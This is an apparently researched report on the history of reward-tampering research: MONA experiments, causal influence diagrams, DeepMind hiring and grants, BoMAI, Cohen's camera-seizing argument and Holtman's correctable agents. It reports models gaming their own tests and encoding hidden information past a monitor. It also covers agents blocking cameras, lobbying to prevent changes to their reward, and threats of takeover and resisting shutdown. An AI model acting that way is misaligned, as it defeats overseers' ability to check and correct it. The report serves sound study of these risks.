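- MONA: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + approval(sᵢ, aᵢ)

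The approval term is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn long plans, but only from steps that the overseer expects to be useful. It gets no credit for a step whose only benefit is to make later cheating possible.

In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass. With MONA, it earned less observed reward but did better on high-quality tests it had never seen.

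Another experiment used artificial loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always matched the right decision, while their cash flow matched it only 70 per cent of the time. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the monitor did not catch this. When the experimenters changed only the applicant's nationality, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

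The third experiment used a grid in which a camera ends the task once it detects a box entering a hole. A far-sighted agent blocked the camera with one box and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In MONA, the approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the trained model learned to pass nationality to that copy, and the cheating returned. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. It can rule out good plans that overseers don't understand, so Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for present systems and intend it for more capable ones.

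MONA derives only partly from causal influence diagrams. Farquhar and colleagues draw the method as a diagram and use the instrumental control incentive from *Agent Incentives* to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. They also describe the content recommender in *Agent Incentives* as a special case of MONA, and Farquhar had already led a 2022 paper that used the diagrams to study incentives. But they present the diagram as a way to formalise an observation about short-sightedness, and the proof is simple given the diagram.

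MONA's training method more closely resembles earlier work on approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents as having a similar target, and decoupled approval as a similar approach. The 2020 approval agents were already short-sighted and learned from far-sighted approval. MONA therefore continues DeepMind's work on tampering, but its central idea also has roots outside DeepMind and does not depend on the diagrams.

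### Does training produce an agent that seeks reward?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued, against a common assumption, that an agent trained with reward need not come to want the reward itself. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led to that action, such as a tendency to pick up nearby rubbish. If the robot never seizes the button during training, no update strengthens seizing it. On this view, we cannot conclude that a trained agent will tamper just because tampering would earn the most reward.

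The objection is weaker against agents that plan with an explicit objective, like AIXI, because they do whatever they score highest. It applies more directly to language models, which training adjusts gradually.

One reply is that Turner criticizes a stronger claim than the theory's. Its diagrams can only rule incentives out, and Everitt and colleagues restrict their paper to the training objective, not whether a trained model adopts it. This answers the objection, but it also limits what the designs can guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes the reward for multi-step cheating but does not ensure that a model won't cheat for other reasons.

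Another reply is that training can reinforce tampering even in an agent that does not want reward. Uesato and colleagues analyse whether the learning algorithm's average update makes approved actions more likely in every state. They found that leaving one correction out of decoupled Q-learning raised tampering from 12 to 19 per cent even though the feedback was the same, a difference that analysing the reward alone would not have revealed.

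Everitt had also accepted part of the point before Turner's essay appeared. In 2021, Langlois and Everitt concluded that many algorithms systematically depart from reward maximisation when something changes their actions, and suggested using this tendency to make agents easier to control.

In two recent experiments, models' existing habits influenced what they learned, which supports Turner's account of how training works. But the models still ended up cheating, so the experiments give little reason to expect safe results. Çağatan and Zhao's boat-race models never tried completing laps, so training reinforced the back-and-forth habit they had already found. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once rewarded mentions of nationality by mistake, yet the ordinarily trained model still hid it. They think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality.

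The key question is therefore whether a model tries tampering during training. Language models start with extensive knowledge of code and tests, so they are much more likely to try it than Turner's robot. In the test-writing experiment, models under both kinds of training tried the multi-step cheat, but only ordinary training reinforced it. In Anthropic's 2024 study, the model even tampered in a way its training had never rewarded, but it did so in only about 0.14 per cent of trials, far less often than a consistent reward maximiser would.

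### Which assumptions hold for language models

The reward-tampering theory fits some parts of language-model training better than others:

| Assumption | Does it hold for language-model agents? |
|---|---|
| The agent can affect the process that produces its reward | Often, in coding tasks where the model can reach the tests or scoring code |
| The agent acts to maximise observed reward | Only partly, since training also reinforces habits that earn less than the maximum |
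| The agent scores predicted futures with a reward function before acting | Usually not, since training typically reinforces answers after scoring them |
| The agent acts in separate steps through clear channels | Roughly, if each message or use of a tool counts as a step |
| The diagram includes every route from action to reward | Doubtful, since models have found routes that their designers overlooked |

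The third row shows the main obstacle to using current-reward-function agents. Developers could freeze a reward model during training, but that would not make the language model use it to compare plans. They would need to add a planner that predicts and scores the results of possible actions, or filter what the model learns, as the Toronto method does. The Toronto researchers tested their filter only on small simulated tasks, where they could usually use the environment's true rules to predict behaviour. There is no comparably accurate simulator for a language model that works on the internet.

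The theory also mainly describes agents that act in the same environment where their reward is computed. Everitt and colleagues expected many results to extend in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but left the details to later work. A language model often receives no reward once people are using it. If it then alters a test, it gains no reward by doing so, and the more likely explanation is a habit or goal it acquired in training. Removing the incentive to tamper during training can make such habits less likely, but developers still have to test the finished model for them.

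## Who moved to DeepMind, and what support did universities offer?

By the end of 2019, DeepMind employed most of the people who had developed the theory of reward tampering, including Everitt and Hutter. Several of them had worked together before they were all at DeepMind. Universities also funded work on the subject, and Hutter won a $276,000 grant the year before he left Canberra. But most of this funding was for fixed-term projects, which was a bigger drawback for a new graduate like Everitt than for a professor like Hutter.

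### The route to London

Hutter joined Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland in 2000 and later supervised Shane Legg's doctorate there. His list of publications up to 2007, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, includes a collection of definitions of intelligence that he and Legg compiled with support from a Swiss research grant. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, so the company had a link to universal AI from the start.

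The others followed over the next decade. The table gives the date by which each person was at DeepMind, and some of them may have joined earlier:

| Person | Background | At DeepMind by | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Doctorate under Hutter in Switzerland | 2010 | Co-founded the company |
| Laurent Orseau | AgroParisTech and INRA, Paris | 2016 | Affiliation on a paper |
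| Jan Leike | Doctorate under Hutter at ANU | 2017 | Affiliation on a paper |
| Tom Everitt | Doctorate under Hutter at ANU | February 2019, perhaps June 2018 | Affiliations on papers |
| Ramana Kumar | Doctorate at Cambridge | June 2019 | Affiliation on a paper |
| Marcus Hutter | Professor at ANU | 2019 | His homepage |
| Tor Lattimore | Doctorate under Hutter at ANU | Uncertain | His homepage confirms the job |

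The date of Everitt's move matters most, because he is the first author of most of the central papers. Everitt and colleagues' safety survey, dated 22 May 2018, lists him only at ANU. Everitt and Hutter's technical report, dated one month later, lists him at both DeepMind and ANU. But its first page refers readers to a 2019 paper, so the report was revised later, and his affiliation may have been updated then. The first paper on causal influence diagrams, from February 2019, lists him at DeepMind. He therefore probably joined between late May 2018 and February 2019.

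Everitt had chosen his subject well before that. Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc*, a short biography from his student years, gives the title of his 2013 master's thesis at Stockholm University as *Universal Induction and Optimization: No Free Lunch?* Universal induction is the theory of prediction that AIXI is based on. He then co-wrote both 2016 papers on agents that change their goals or fake their rewards at ANU, which had therefore trained him in this subject before DeepMind hired him. His doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), is also from ANU, although the catalogue year may be later than the year he submitted it.

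Hutter dates his own move to 2019, and he kept his ties with ANU. An older encyclopedia article, *Marcus Hutter*, describes him as on leave from his professorship, while his homepage now lists him as an honorary professor. It is not clear when his status changed.

Lattimore also went from ANU to DeepMind, but he did not become a safety researcher. Although the later safety papers drew on his work with Hutter, he worked for many years on bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. He now works on SynthID, Google's system for marking AI-generated content.

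### Colleagues before they shared an employer

Everitt and Hutter were still at ANU when they wrote the 2017 paper on corrupted rewards with three DeepMind co-authors. In the 2018 report, they thank Krakovna and Leike for comments on drafts. The research therefore does not divide neatly into university work before Everitt's move and company work after it.

Elliot Catt was a doctoral student at ANU from July 2018 to April 2022. In his thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he names Hutter and Joel Veness as his supervisors and credits Orseau with further guidance. Hutter was a DeepMind employee for most of Catt's doctorate, and Australian public money paid for part of the research.

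Everitt also kept working with universities. When Stockholm University interviewed him for *He became an AI researcher* in 2023, he was leading researchers from several universities in Europe and North America.

### What they have said about moving

The closest thing to a stated motive is in that interview, where Everitt told Stockholm University that his studies had led to "what I would say is my dream job". He was explaining the value of a flexible mathematics degree, not why he chose DeepMind over a university. He also said that AI would have a very large effect on society and that he hoped his group's results would eventually help policymakers, but a university researcher could have the same hope. The interview appeared at least four years after he joined, so it is weak evidence of what he was thinking in 2018.

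Hutter announces his move on his homepage without giving a reason. In *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter*, which he seems to have written around 2010, he attributes most of his career to two lifelong goals, a physical theory of everything and artificial intelligence, but adds that research "adapts to trends, chances, and the local environment". This suggests he would not have been surprised if a new employer changed his work, though he wrote it years before he joined DeepMind. Neither man's remarks explain why Legg chose to build a company in 2010.

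### Public money in Canberra

The main public support for the work at ANU was grant DP150104590 from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the government body that funds most university research outside medicine. In *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, Hutter credits this grant for the 2021 reward-tampering paper, even though all four authors worked at DeepMind by then. He also credits it for seven other publications between 2021 and 2024, including a textbook on universal AI.

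These credits are evidence that DeepMind did not pay for all of the work that appeared under its name. They do not show that ANU was still spending the grant in 2024, because researchers often credit a grant that paid for an early stage of a project, and the reward-tampering paper grew out of the 2018 report.

The ARC grant was probably for a general theory of intelligence. In 2015, the Australian National University's *Research Fellow Position Available at AI@RSCS@ANU* advertised a three-year job on a project to find "a unifying foundation for intelligent agents", with a salary of A$90,000 to A$100,000 a year plus 17 per cent in pension contributions. In 2016, *News and Events*, the bulletin of the ILLC, a logic institute in Amsterdam, advertised a two-year job in Hutter's team on a project called "Unifying Foundations for Intelligent Agents". The dates and subject match the ARC grant, but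 that does not prove the grant funded this project.

If this was the same grant, researchers at ANU could study safety without funding specifically for it. Hutter had led an earlier project there, *From Universal Induction to Intelligent Systems*, from 2009 to 2012. ANU therefore had a record of supporting this kind of theory through individual projects.

### The 2018 grant for the control problem

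In July 2018, Hutter won a grant specifically for safety research from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that tries to steer technology away from large-scale risks. It was one of ten FLI grants, paid for by Elon Musk, that Conn (2018) announced in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*. All ten went to researchers at universities or colleges, in amounts from $78,289 to $276,000. Hutter's tied for the largest with one for a programme on AI governance led by Allan Dafoe, then at Yale.

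The title of Hutter's project was "The Control Problem for Universal AI: A Formal Investigation". The control problem is how people can keep control of an agent more intelligent than they are. In the abstract, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (2023), Hutter argues that his theory lacks an account of agents that are part of the world they act in. He lists four gaps:

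- the ideal agent does not model itself reliably
- the theory covers only one agent at a time
- the agent does not explore safely
- researchers do not understand well how to give it goals that match human values

The first and last of these gaps are close to reward tampering, so Hutter was planning to continue this line of research at ANU about a year before he left.

At the exchange rate of the time, $276,000 was about A$370,000. On the salary scale ANU advertised in 2015, that would have paid one research fellow for a little over three years, not counting the university's overheads. The Future of Life Institute's call for applications, *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition*, allowed recipients to spend the money on salaries for students and researchers.

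In the same call, FLI said it wanted to fund research that would "otherwise go unperformed". It expected that good candidates for its funding would generally be poor candidates for government agencies or corporate research. Hutter does not fit that expectation well, because the ARC had already funded his theory and a company hired him by the end of the following year.

Krakovna, who worked at DeepMind and had co-founded FLI, also linked the two organizations. Conn quotes her welcoming the new grants. The announcement does not show who chose the recipients.

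### What happened to the grant

It is unclear how much of the grant ANU spent, or on what. The $276,000 is the amount FLI recommended, and FLI's project page does not show how the money was used.

Around 2018, Hutter advertised a job in his team with "funding from multiple sources" in *One Research Fellow Position Available at RSCS@ANU*. He did not name the sources, so it is unclear whether they included the FLI grant. He later marked the job as no longer available. He also postponed a set of doctoral scholarships and a postdoctoral position in 2018, according to his homepage. He did not explain the postponement, which could have been an early sign that he was leaving.

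After the move, Hutter wrote in *Available Jobs and Student Projects* that he was still affiliated with ANU but "can't hire new people", and that he would help supervise new doctoral students only in exceptional circumstances. That ruled out the most obvious use of the grant, unless someone else at ANU took it over or he had already committed the money.

In his publication list, Hutter credits the ARC grant eight times in the entries from December 2020 to 2024 and never mentions FLI. FLI's money therefore probably did not pay for much of the work he published in those years. It could still have supported papers from 2018 to 2020, students' living costs or travel, and ANU could have returned some or all of it.

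### Who paid for the Oxford and Toronto authors

Research on causal influence diagrams also received outside funding. In January 2020, Carey and colleagues published the paper that introduced the concept later named the instrumental control incentive. They acknowledged funding from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a British research centre with funding from a charitable trust, and from Canada's public Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council.

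The acknowledgements do not match funders to authors, but the Leverhulme money probably supported Carey, at Oxford, and the Canadian award probably supported Langlois, at Toronto. The Canadian reference number begins with the abbreviation for a national doctoral scholarship.

The paper's two lead authors therefore had at least some support from outside DeepMind. The paper was still not an independent university result, because Langlois also had a DeepMind affiliation and the other two authors, Everitt and Legg, were DeepMind employees. The outside support suggests that DeepMind contributed partly by bringing together people whom others were paying.

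### Grants were easier to find than lasting jobs

There is good evidence that a determined researcher could find money for AI safety at a university. FLI had already announced a larger programme in 2015, in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Australian public funding also continued after Hutter left. In December 2019, the ARC approved A$460,522 for *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, a three-year project that began a year later. However, the ARC classed it as research in the humanities, arts and social sciences, so it was not an obvious place to work on theorems about reward functions.

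ANU was also recruiting. In 2017, Hutter sent *PhD Scholarships and Lecturer positions at ANU* to a mailing list, and a lecturer's job can lead to a permanent career. His undated notice *Multiple positions* advertised several jobs in Humanising Machine Intelligence, an ANU project to design more ethical systems. These posts were in neighbouring subjects or in AI generally, and a specialist in reward tampering would have had to compete for them with people from other fields.

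Jobs in the subject itself were fewer and usually short-term. The two fellowships in Hutter's team lasted three years and two years, with a possible extension. Student funding was also limited. Hutter said a doctoral scholarship was worth about $30,000 a year for three to four years, and warned that people from outside Australia would find one "quite difficult to get".

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was one of the few other places that hired people for this work. Daniel Dewey, who had proposed value learning in 2011, was working there by April 2015, when he advertised a fellowship in AI safety at £30,434 to £37,394 a year in *Research position on AI at Future of Humanity Institute* (Dewey, 2015). He wrote that he hoped the institute would find funding for more such positions. Almost three years later, the institute said in an advert that it had three technical safety researchers and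 two more posts open. It also ran a joint seminar on AI safety with DeepMind, so researchers who chose Oxford would still have met DeepMind's staff regularly.

The shortage of long-term academic jobs is a plausible reason for Everitt's move to DeepMind. He was finishing a doctorate, and his likely alternative in academia was a two- or three-year fellowship. Hutter's new grant could have paid for one, but FLI announced it on 25 July 2018, when Everitt may already have joined DeepMind. He could probably have stayed in Canberra for a few years, with no assurance of a job after that.

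It explains much less about Hutter's move. He left despite having a professorship, a public grant and a new private one. Better-resourced colleagues, higher pay or freedom from teaching might have attracted him, but he names none of these on his website.

His departure also reduced ANU's capacity for this research. A university grant usually depends on the person who leads it, and ANU's group on universal AI depended heavily on him. Once he could no longer hire, there were fewer places in Canberra for researchers like Everitt. If universities produced less of this research after 2019, part of the reason may be that DeepMind had recruited the person who would have led it.

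## What did researchers outside DeepMind produce on the same problems?

Researchers outside DeepMind kept publishing on reward tampering and correctable agents after 2018, but most of them wrote with DeepMind staff, used DeepMind's diagrams or discussed their ideas with Everitt. Koen Holtman's work in the Netherlands is the closest to an independent comparison. He started from ideas that Armstrong had published in 2015 and described an agent much like the TI-ignoring one at about the same time as Everitt and his co-authors.

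A result that borrows an idea is less independent than one that borrows only notation, because authors can usually present the same idea in another notation.

### An agent in a sealed room

In May 2019, Michael Cohen at Oxford, Badri Vellambi at the University of Cincinnati and Hutter, still listed at ANU, posted *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. It describes an ideal agent called BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence") that should eventually have no interest in gaining power over the outside world.

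The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The work is divided into episodes, and the agent tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until all the episode's rewards are fixed, so the agent would gain no reward from seizing power outside.

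Cohen and his co-authors drew this as a causal graph, using conventions from the DeepMind paper on influence diagrams that had appeared three months earlier. In the graph, no path leads from the agent's actions through the outside world to a reward it is trying to maximise. But they warned that a good diagram does not guarantee good behaviour, because the agent acts on a learned model of the world. That model might equate the reward with the number in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both versions fit all the agent's past rewards. An agent with the wrong model might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changes the memory.

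They dealt with this by making the agent prefer models that need little memory. A model's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the memory it uses to predict events during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. A model of the room alone can leave out any changes in the outside world until the episode ends. A model in which outside events change the current rewards has to simulate both the room and the outside world. If that takes ten extra memory cells, and the models are otherwise equal, the larger one starts with about a thousandth of the smaller one's weight when β is 0.5, and a ten-billionth when β is 0.1.

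The safety theorem states that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with "benign" models approaches 1. In a benign model, the current episode's rewards do not depend on what the agent's current actions cause outside. Another theorem shows that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the agent's actions in some episodes. The agent hands over to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more, so it does this less as there is less left to learn.

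Both theorems assume that the true world is among the models the agent considers. The safety theorem also assumes that every accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. In support, the paper reports that the better-scoring programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This evidence is only loosely related to the assumption, which the paper acknowledges in calling for more formal study of it.

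The main objection is that the guarantee applies only in the limit, while an advanced agent could do harm before then. The paper argues informally that the agent would learn that reward stops when the door opens long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A smaller β strengthens the eventual guarantee but favours models too small to be accurate, so the agent might need more evidence to find the true one. The agent is also impossible to build, because it would have to simulate the world many times over. Even in theory, it may give the operator convincing answers instead of correct ones. A follow-up, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), has the same main result and still calls the design impractical.

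Most of the BoMAI paper's content did not depend on DeepMind. The paper credits AIXI, earlier work on knowledge-seeking agents, and Oxford research on "oracles", systems that only answer questions. The diagram helps explain the design, but the theorems depend on the memory penalty. Everitt commented on the work, so it was not completely separate from DeepMind, but it is still fair evidence that university researchers would have continued to apply universal AI to tampering without DeepMind. It also used short-sightedness as a remedy a year before DeepMind tested short-sighted approval in REALab.

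### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

Cohen returned to the subject in 2022 with Hutter and Michael Osborne, an Oxford professor. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, they examine when a very capable agent would discover input tampering for itself.

Their own summary in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, begins with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera saw. To find out which is right, it can put paper showing a different number in front of the camera. It will receive the number on the paper as its reward, conclude that only what the camera sees matters, and from then on try to control that.

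Cohen and his co-authors argue that such an agent would never have a reason to stop protecting the camera, because it could always use more energy to reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who might interfere. They conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably leave people without enough energy to survive.

In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview, Cohen went through the argument's six assumptions. The right-hand column gives cases from the interview in which each might fail:

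| Assumption | When it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent thinks of possible sources of its reward at least as well as people do | The task is narrow enough for fixed habits to work |
| It plans rationally and values information | Designers deliberately make it plan differently |
| It is not strongly biased towards the explanation its designers intended | It only plays chess, so "winning earns reward" is by far the simplest explanation |
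| Testing the explanations costs little | It cares only about the next few rewards |
| Some of its possible actions would let it take control | It works in a sealed room like BoMAI's |
| It can beat less capable opponents | It is not much more capable than the people opposing it |

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on the agent's time horizon, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the camera's reading determines its reward. Honest work earns 0.6 points per step, controlling the camera would earn 1 point per step if the camera does determine reward, and the test would lose it 3 points. Over 1,000 steps, the expected gain from testing is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 points, which far exceeds the 3 points lost. Over 20 steps, the expected gain is only 0.8 points, so the test is not worthwhile.

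Designers might try to rule out the camera explanation by showing the agent a covered camera and pressing a button that means "this reward does not count". Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt the slightly longer explanation that reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. He thought it worth investigating whether many such steps could make the wrong explanation too complicated for the agent to consider.

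Turner makes the chief objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that training with reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward. In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on a discussion site, the writer Gwern had disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

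Cohen answered that some tasks require an agent to work out its goal while acting. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of success, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. This argument is convincing for an agent that keeps learning what counts as success, but less so for one that has stopped learning and acts on habits from training. Cohen accepted that present methods can produce agents with fixed ideas about their goals, but he expected the fixed ideas to limit what those agents could do.

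Short-sighted agents are one remedy he discussed. Another comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which he wrote with Hutter. Their agent keeps several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model that predicts the lowest reward. If three models predict rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 for ordinary work, and 1, 1 and 0 for seizing the camera, the agent values ordinary work at 0.5 and seizing the camera at 0. A sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids drastic new actions because at least one of its models will predict a bad result.

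The 2022 paper is weaker evidence than BoMAI of what universities would have done alone, because Hutter had been at DeepMind since 2019. But its lead author, Cohen, was at Oxford, and its conclusion extends an argument about the delusion box that Ring and Orseau made outside DeepMind in 2011. The paper adds an account of how an agent would become confident enough to fake its observations.

### Holtman's correctable agents

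Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) described a "safety layer" for an agent whose users can upload a new reward function at any time. It extended a design from his 2019 paper, written the same year Everitt and his co-authors posted theirs. Holtman listed no university or company affiliation.

The agent has a permanent outer reward function that looks up whichever function the users uploaded last. When users replace an old function p with a new one i, the outer function adds a single compensating payment to that step's reward:

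reward = i(x, x′) + V(p) − V(i)

Here x and x′ are the states before and after the step. V(p) is the total future reward the agent would expect if p stayed in place forever, and V(i) is the same for i. If the agent expected 200 points under the old function and expects 100 under the new one, it receives the 100-point difference, so it gains nothing by delaying the change or causing it.

Holtman tested this on a simulated car factory. Each petrol car is worth 2 points and each electric car 1 point, until people decide they prefer electric cars and upload a function that deducts 2 points for each petrol car. At each step, the agent can build ten cars of one kind, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to postpone their decision. The factory can earn 20 points per step before the change and 10 after it, so if a round of lobbying delays the decision by one step, the agent loses 2 points and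 gains 10. Without the safety layer, the agent lobbied, and with enough influence it prevented the change altogether. With the layer, it never lobbied in this simulation.

Holtman also proved that an agent with the layer acts exactly as if its present reward function would never change, which is how a TI-ignoring agent plans. He called the side effect "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, the agent stopped production to build equipment for making petrol cars just before its reward function changed, and then never used the equipment. In another, it neglected its electric-car equipment, which later broke down. Holtman corrected this by adding a penalty to the reward function.

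The layer does not always remove the motive to lobby. In a second version of the factory, people disable the petrol equipment if the agent seems to ignore their new function. The compensation depends on an imagined future in which the agent ignores the new function and loses the equipment, so it can be worth less than postponing the change. In this version, agents with moderate influence lobbied, but those with very little or a great deal did not.

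Holtman needed a condition very similar to the reward-tampering paper's "private" assumption, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. His 2019 paper already contained a version of it. Everitt and his co-authors regarded the exact assumptions as their main contribution, so it matters that an outsider had found a similar one from a different starting point.

Holtman took his use of influence diagrams from DeepMind. He drew one for his agent and found that it also fitted the version of the agent without the safety layer, since the two differ only in the formula for the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) therefore uses two diagrams. A "learning world" diagram shows how the agent interacts with its real environment, and a "planning world" diagram shows the imagined environment in which it chooses its actions. The designers deliberately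 make the two worlds differ. For example, pressing the stop button has no effect in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to protect itself from the button.

An agent can still have indirect reasons to block access to the button. In Holtman's example, an agent that considers threatening people to make them help it might block access first, because people are more likely to give in if they cannot stop the agent.

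Holtman thanked Everitt for discussions, and by 2020 he was citing DeepMind's papers. But the compensating reward came from Armstrong's work, and Holtman's 2020 agent did not need causal influence diagrams. His work is therefore good evidence that somebody outside DeepMind would have reached a design like the TI-ignoring agent by about 2020. It is weaker evidence that a university researcher would have done so, since he was not working at a university.

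### Canberra after 2018

Catt, one of Hutter's students, did his doctoral research at ANU from 2018 to 2022. He used a computer to check proofs about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. He also studied how to express many kinds of action in one format, and whether an agent can learn as well when its rewards are only 0 or 1. That last question concerns how much information a reward carries, not whether the agent can interfere with it.

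Two chapters, both based on papers written with Cohen, are more closely related to safety. An agent guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every environment has to keep trying unfamiliar actions. The second paper proves that one of these actions will eventually destroy or disable the agent. Catt and Cohen's alternative, Mentee, explores by following a human mentor, as BoMAI does. In a grid with traps, it outperformed agents that explored on their own.

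None of the thesis's main results is about reward tampering. A student of Hutter's could therefore work on safety and universal AI without studying it, though others at ANU may have done so. Counting ANU's publications would be misleading, because the university's research portal lists the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues as its own output. The clearest continuation of Hutter's work on tampering was at Oxford, where Cohen led it.

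### The Causal Incentives Working Group

Carey and Everitt founded this group in late 2020 to study incentives with causal models. Carey was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which announced that the group also included researchers from elsewhere in Oxford and from Toronto. The institute credited the group with four early papers, including the reward-tampering paper, which Everitt and his co-authors had already posted in 2019.

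Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial, listed 13 members. Five were at Oxford, two at Imperial College London and two at Google DeepMind. The others were at New York University, King's College London, University College London and the University of Barcelona. University members led much of the research:

| Subject | Lead author | Published | Everitt a co-author? |
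|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibria in diagrams with several agents | Lewis Hammond, Oxford | 2021 | Yes |
| Software for analysing influence diagrams | James Fox, Oxford | 2021 | Yes |
| Causal games | Lewis Hammond, Oxford | 2023 | Yes |
| Forgetful agents in diagrams with several agents | James Fox, Oxford | 2023 | No |
| Human control | Ryan Carey, Oxford | 2023 | Yes |
| Deception | Francis Rhys Ward, Imperial | 2023 | Yes |
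| Decision theories | Matt MacDermott, Imperial | 2023 | Yes |
| Intention and instrumental goals | Francis Rhys Ward, Imperial | 2024 | Yes |

A causal game is a causal diagram with several decision-makers, each with its own utility. Hammond, Fox and their co-authors gave each agent's policy its own node, so researchers can distinguish changes made before the agents choose their policies from changes made after. In the tutorial's example, a helper system gives feedback on a learning agent's work, and somebody alters the helper so that it always approves. The learning agent can take advantage of the alteration if it knows about it when choosing its policy. Otherwise, it will act as though the helper were still checking its work. The same tools can represent the risk that the two systems cooperate to manipulate the person they both serve.

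Carey and Everitt's work on human control is closer to the earlier research on correction. It gives three conditions under which a system that people can switch off does no harm on average:

- obedience: the system shuts down when the person tells it to
- vigilance: the person orders a shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing would be worse than stopping
- caution: shutting down does no harm on average

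If all three hold, the person stops the system whenever continuing looks worse than a shutdown, so the expected outcome is at least as good as that of a harmless shutdown. Vigilance is hard to guarantee when the system can hide what it is doing.

Ward's papers define deception and intention in causal terms. An instrumental control incentive describes what an optimal agent could gain by influencing a variable, whereas intention concerns why a particular agent acted. Ward and his co-authors connected their definition of intention to behaviour that researchers can test in language models. Such a test might help separate deliberate tampering from accidents, which the REALab measure could not do.

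The Causal Incentives Working Group's papers are weak evidence of what universities would have done without DeepMind, because Everitt is an author of 18 of the 20 papers on the group's website. Fox's paper on forgetful agents shows that the university members could extend the theory without a DeepMind co-author, but by then the theory included several years of joint work. Diagrams with several agents originated in university research by Koller and Milch in 2003, so some of this research might have happened anyway. It is less likely that the same people would have applied it to AI safety together, since a DeepMind employee helped to start the group and wrote papers with most of its lead authors.

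Researchers outside the group were still using causal influence diagrams in 2026. In April 2025, the newest papers on the group's website were from 2024, but this is weak evidence that the group had stopped working, because research groups often update their websites late.

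## How did the pace and subject of the work change at DeepMind?

In his first two full years at DeepMind, Everitt published on AI safety at the same rate as in 2016 and 2017, when he was at ANU. His output rose in 2021, after he had begun writing with more university researchers. His methods had changed earlier, in 2019, when he and his co-authors began to rely mainly on influence diagrams and small experiments instead of proofs about ideal agents. After 2021, the group's subject also changed, from how to stop an agent from interfering with its reward to what an agent is and what it must know about the world.

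### The publication record

The list below includes every paper found that Everitt wrote or co-wrote on AI safety or causal models of agents. Each paper counts once, in the year it first appeared. Most entries come from the *Tom Everitt* page on dblp, a computer-science bibliography. The page stops in April 2024, so the later counts are minimums. The list leaves out two of Everitt's papers on search algorithms and one on exploration, as well as DeepMind's work without Everitt, such as MONA.

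| Year | Papers | Subjects and lead authors, with institutions where known |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | Decision theory (Everitt, ANU) |
| 2016 | 3 | Self-modification; faked rewards (both Everitt, ANU); death of ideal agents (Martin, ANU) |
| 2017 | 3 | Corrupted rewards (Everitt, ANU); off switches (Wängberg); gridworlds (Leike, DeepMind) |
| 2018 | 3 | Safety survey (Everitt, ANU); failures of reward processes (Everitt, DeepMind and ANU); reward modelling (Leike, DeepMind) |
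| 2019 | 3 | Influence diagrams; safety frameworks (both Everitt, DeepMind); reward tampering (Everitt, DeepMind and ANU) |
| 2020 | 3 | Control incentives (Carey, Oxford); REALab (Kumar, DeepMind); decoupled approval (Uesato, DeepMind) |
| 2021 | 6 | Agent incentives (Everitt, DeepMind); modified actions (Langlois, DeepMind and Toronto); several agents (Hammond, Oxford); software (Fox, Oxford); language agents (Kenton, DeepMind); delusions in sequence models (Ortega, DeepMind) |
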